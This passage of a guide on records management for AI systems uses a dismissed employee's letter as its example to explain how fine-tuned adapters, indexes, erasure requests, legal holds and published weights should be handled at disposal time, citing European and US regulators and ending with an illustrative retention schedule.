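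For the company's own systems, the best plan begins about four months before the destruction date. The engineers train the next adapter without the letter or the rest of the night supervisor's case file, which expires at the same time and gives the same reasons for his dismissal. The records officer has them test the old adapter while she still has the letter. If the letter is easy to recover, the company withdraws that adapter at once instead of waiting for the normal date.

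On the destruction date, she deletes the index entries, the training copy and the scan, shreds the paper, and confirms that no known copy of the old adapter remains. Some backups may still contain the letter for a few weeks.

### One erasure request against a large shared model

Suppose the night supervisor asks the developer of a widely used language model to erase what the model reveals about him. The CNIL would weigh the sensitivity of the information and the harm from disclosure against the cost and practicality of a remedy.

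In its first example, a public figure asks a developer to remove her from a model that accurately describes the roles of public figures. The developer can in principle refuse, because retraining is very expensive. In the second, a customer discovers that a model built for insurers reveals the financial settlement of his claim, and the developer must in principle offer a solution. A private employee's dismissal is much closer to the insurance case.

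The developer first has to find out where the information comes from. The CNIL points out that people may blame a model for something that a connected database supplied. If one of the developer's customers added that database, the night supervisor has to send his request to that customer.

Retraining a large model for one person would usually be disproportionate, so the practical answer is to filter the model's outputs now and remove that person's data before the next training run. The CNIL accepts filters if the developer shows that people cannot get around them. It prefers general rules, which detect and replace personal data in outputs, to a blacklist of people who have objected. A blacklist leaves gaps in the model's answers that may help someone work out who is on it.

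The ICO is more sceptical of filters. In its December 2024 consultation response, it said they may not be enough because the data stays in the model. It had received 28 responses but no clear, verifiable evidence from developers of practical measures that would let people exercise their rights. It warned that, depending on the developer's legal basis, processing may be unlawful without effective tools for exercising those rights. It says in other guidance that a request is not excessive merely because AI makes it harder to fulfil. A UK developer would therefore be unwise to offer a filter as a permanent solution without showing why nothing more was possible.

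### A record under legal hold

Suppose the night supervisor sues over his dismissal, so the company has to keep the letter beyond year seven. This legal hold requires only preservation. Once the company has saved a copy of whatever the case concerns, it can remove the letter from the live index and leave it out of the next training run. A carelessly written inheritance rule would instead keep the index entries and the adapter in use for as long as the letter exists.

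The retention schedule should therefore give separate dates for taking a record out of use and destroying it. The dates are normally the same, but a hold postpones only destruction. Ramsden and Loring (2026), in *Ephemerality and Managing Records in the Age of AI*, recommend checking in advance that a hold can preserve the relevant AI material without keeping every interaction.

### A model fine-tuned on a few sensitive files

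If a company trains an adapter on twelve harassment investigations, each file supplies about a twelfth of the training data, and the engineers will probably repeat the files many times for the training to have any effect. Memorization is therefore a serious risk. The main objection to inheritance doesn't apply here, because retraining on so little text takes very little compute and there are at most twelve destruction dates.

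The company should destroy the adapter on the earliest destruction date among the files it was trained on. It can then train another on the remaining files, but an adapter becomes harder to justify as fewer files remain. Putting the relevant file in the prompt when an investigator needs it would usually be safer.

### Weights already published

No disposal rule lets a company destroy copies of its weights that strangers have downloaded, so the CNIL recommends only that the company encourage recipients of earlier versions to delete or replace them. After withdrawing the download, the company should record the old weights as "withdrawn", since "destroyed" would be false.

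An extractability test is still worth running on published weights. If the letter is easy to recover, the company may need to warn the night supervisor, who can then prepare for the disclosure even though nobody can reverse it.

### A specimen schedule

The following schedule is an illustration for the example company, not legal advice or an official model. A legal hold suspends destruction under every line of the schedule.

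| Item | Retention and disposal | Evidence an auditor could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Index entries, generated summaries and cached answers | Delete by the source record's destruction date. Clear disks within 7 days and backups within 90. | Deletion and clean-up logs, a repeat search, a list of backups with expiry dates |
| Fine-tuning dataset and its tokenised copies | Remove each record by its destruction date. Delete old versions when the next adapter enters service. | Manifests from before and after, and token counts that match the training log |
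| Adapter in service | Replace every 3 months, leaving out records due within 4 months. Destroy the old version within 1 month. | The new manifest, a hash that matches the adapter in use, a destruction entry for each old copy |
| Checkpoints | Destroy when the finished adapter enters service. | A storage listing compared with the model register |
| Adapter trained on a few sensitive files | Destroy on the earliest destruction date among the files. | The manifest, the destruction entry and a list of everyone who held a copy |
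| Supplier's base model | Follow the contract. | The version in use, and the supplier's terms on prompts, logs and training |
| Model register, training logs and test reports | Destroy 6 years after the system is replaced. | The documents themselves, checked for text from expired records |
| Disposal log | Destroy 6 years after the last model trained on the record has gone. | Entries for a sample of expired records |

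The six-year retention period for documentation follows the University of Washington's rule. The National Archives also requires federal agencies to keep disposal reports for at least six years, while the New Jersey Division of Revenue and Enterprise Services lists them as permanent in its sample schedule. A permanent log is safe only if its entries reveal nothing about the people in the destroyed records.

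New Jersey also shows how an agency could set one retention period for a whole AI system. It calls this the easiest approach to administer, but warns that agencies may keep some records too long and destroy others too early. Separate lines in the schedule avoid that problem here, because the index entries and the training logs need very different periods. A federal agency would need the National Archives' approval before adopting a schedule like this.

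An auditor can pick a random sample of expired letters from the retention schedule, rather than checking them all, and trace each one through the index, the manifests and the adapters. If more than 5 per cent of disposals had failed, the chance of finding no failure among 59 letters would be less than 0.95⁵⁹, or about 5 per cent. Finding no failures in a sample of 59 would therefore be good evidence that at least 95 per cent of disposals had succeeded, as far as one can tell from the logs and tests.

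### Planning for disposal before training

Leaving a letter out of the training data is easier than removing it from a model later. Before training, the company can compare each record's remaining retention period with the time it expects to use the model, and put records that would expire first only in the index. The dismissal letter had less than three years left when the company fine-tuned its drafting model, so this check would have excluded it if the company had expected to use the adapter for three years without rebuilding it.

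The DSK gives further reasons to prefer an index for such records. Staff can easily tell a person what an index holds about him, which they cannot do with what a model has learned. An organisation that supplies facts through an index may also be able to use a smaller language model trained on less data, so there may be less personal data to extract from it. The DSK cautions that adding an index does not make an unlawfully trained model lawful.

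If the company wants its model to learn from the letters, it can remove the personal details first. The CNIL asks developers to prioritise anonymising the training data because the later remedies are unsatisfactory. If the model only has to learn the company's tone, replacing each name, date and reason with an invented one would lose very little. The company would still have to check for unusual circumstances that identify someone without a name.

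The remaining preparations are mostly administrative. The ICO notes that a well-organised system for managing models makes retraining and replacing them cheaper. Ramsden and Loring advise securing contractual rights to retrieve, preserve and delete AI-related information, including after the contract ends. If a company waits until year seven to negotiate these rights, its supplier may still hold logs quoting the letter and have no duty to delete them.
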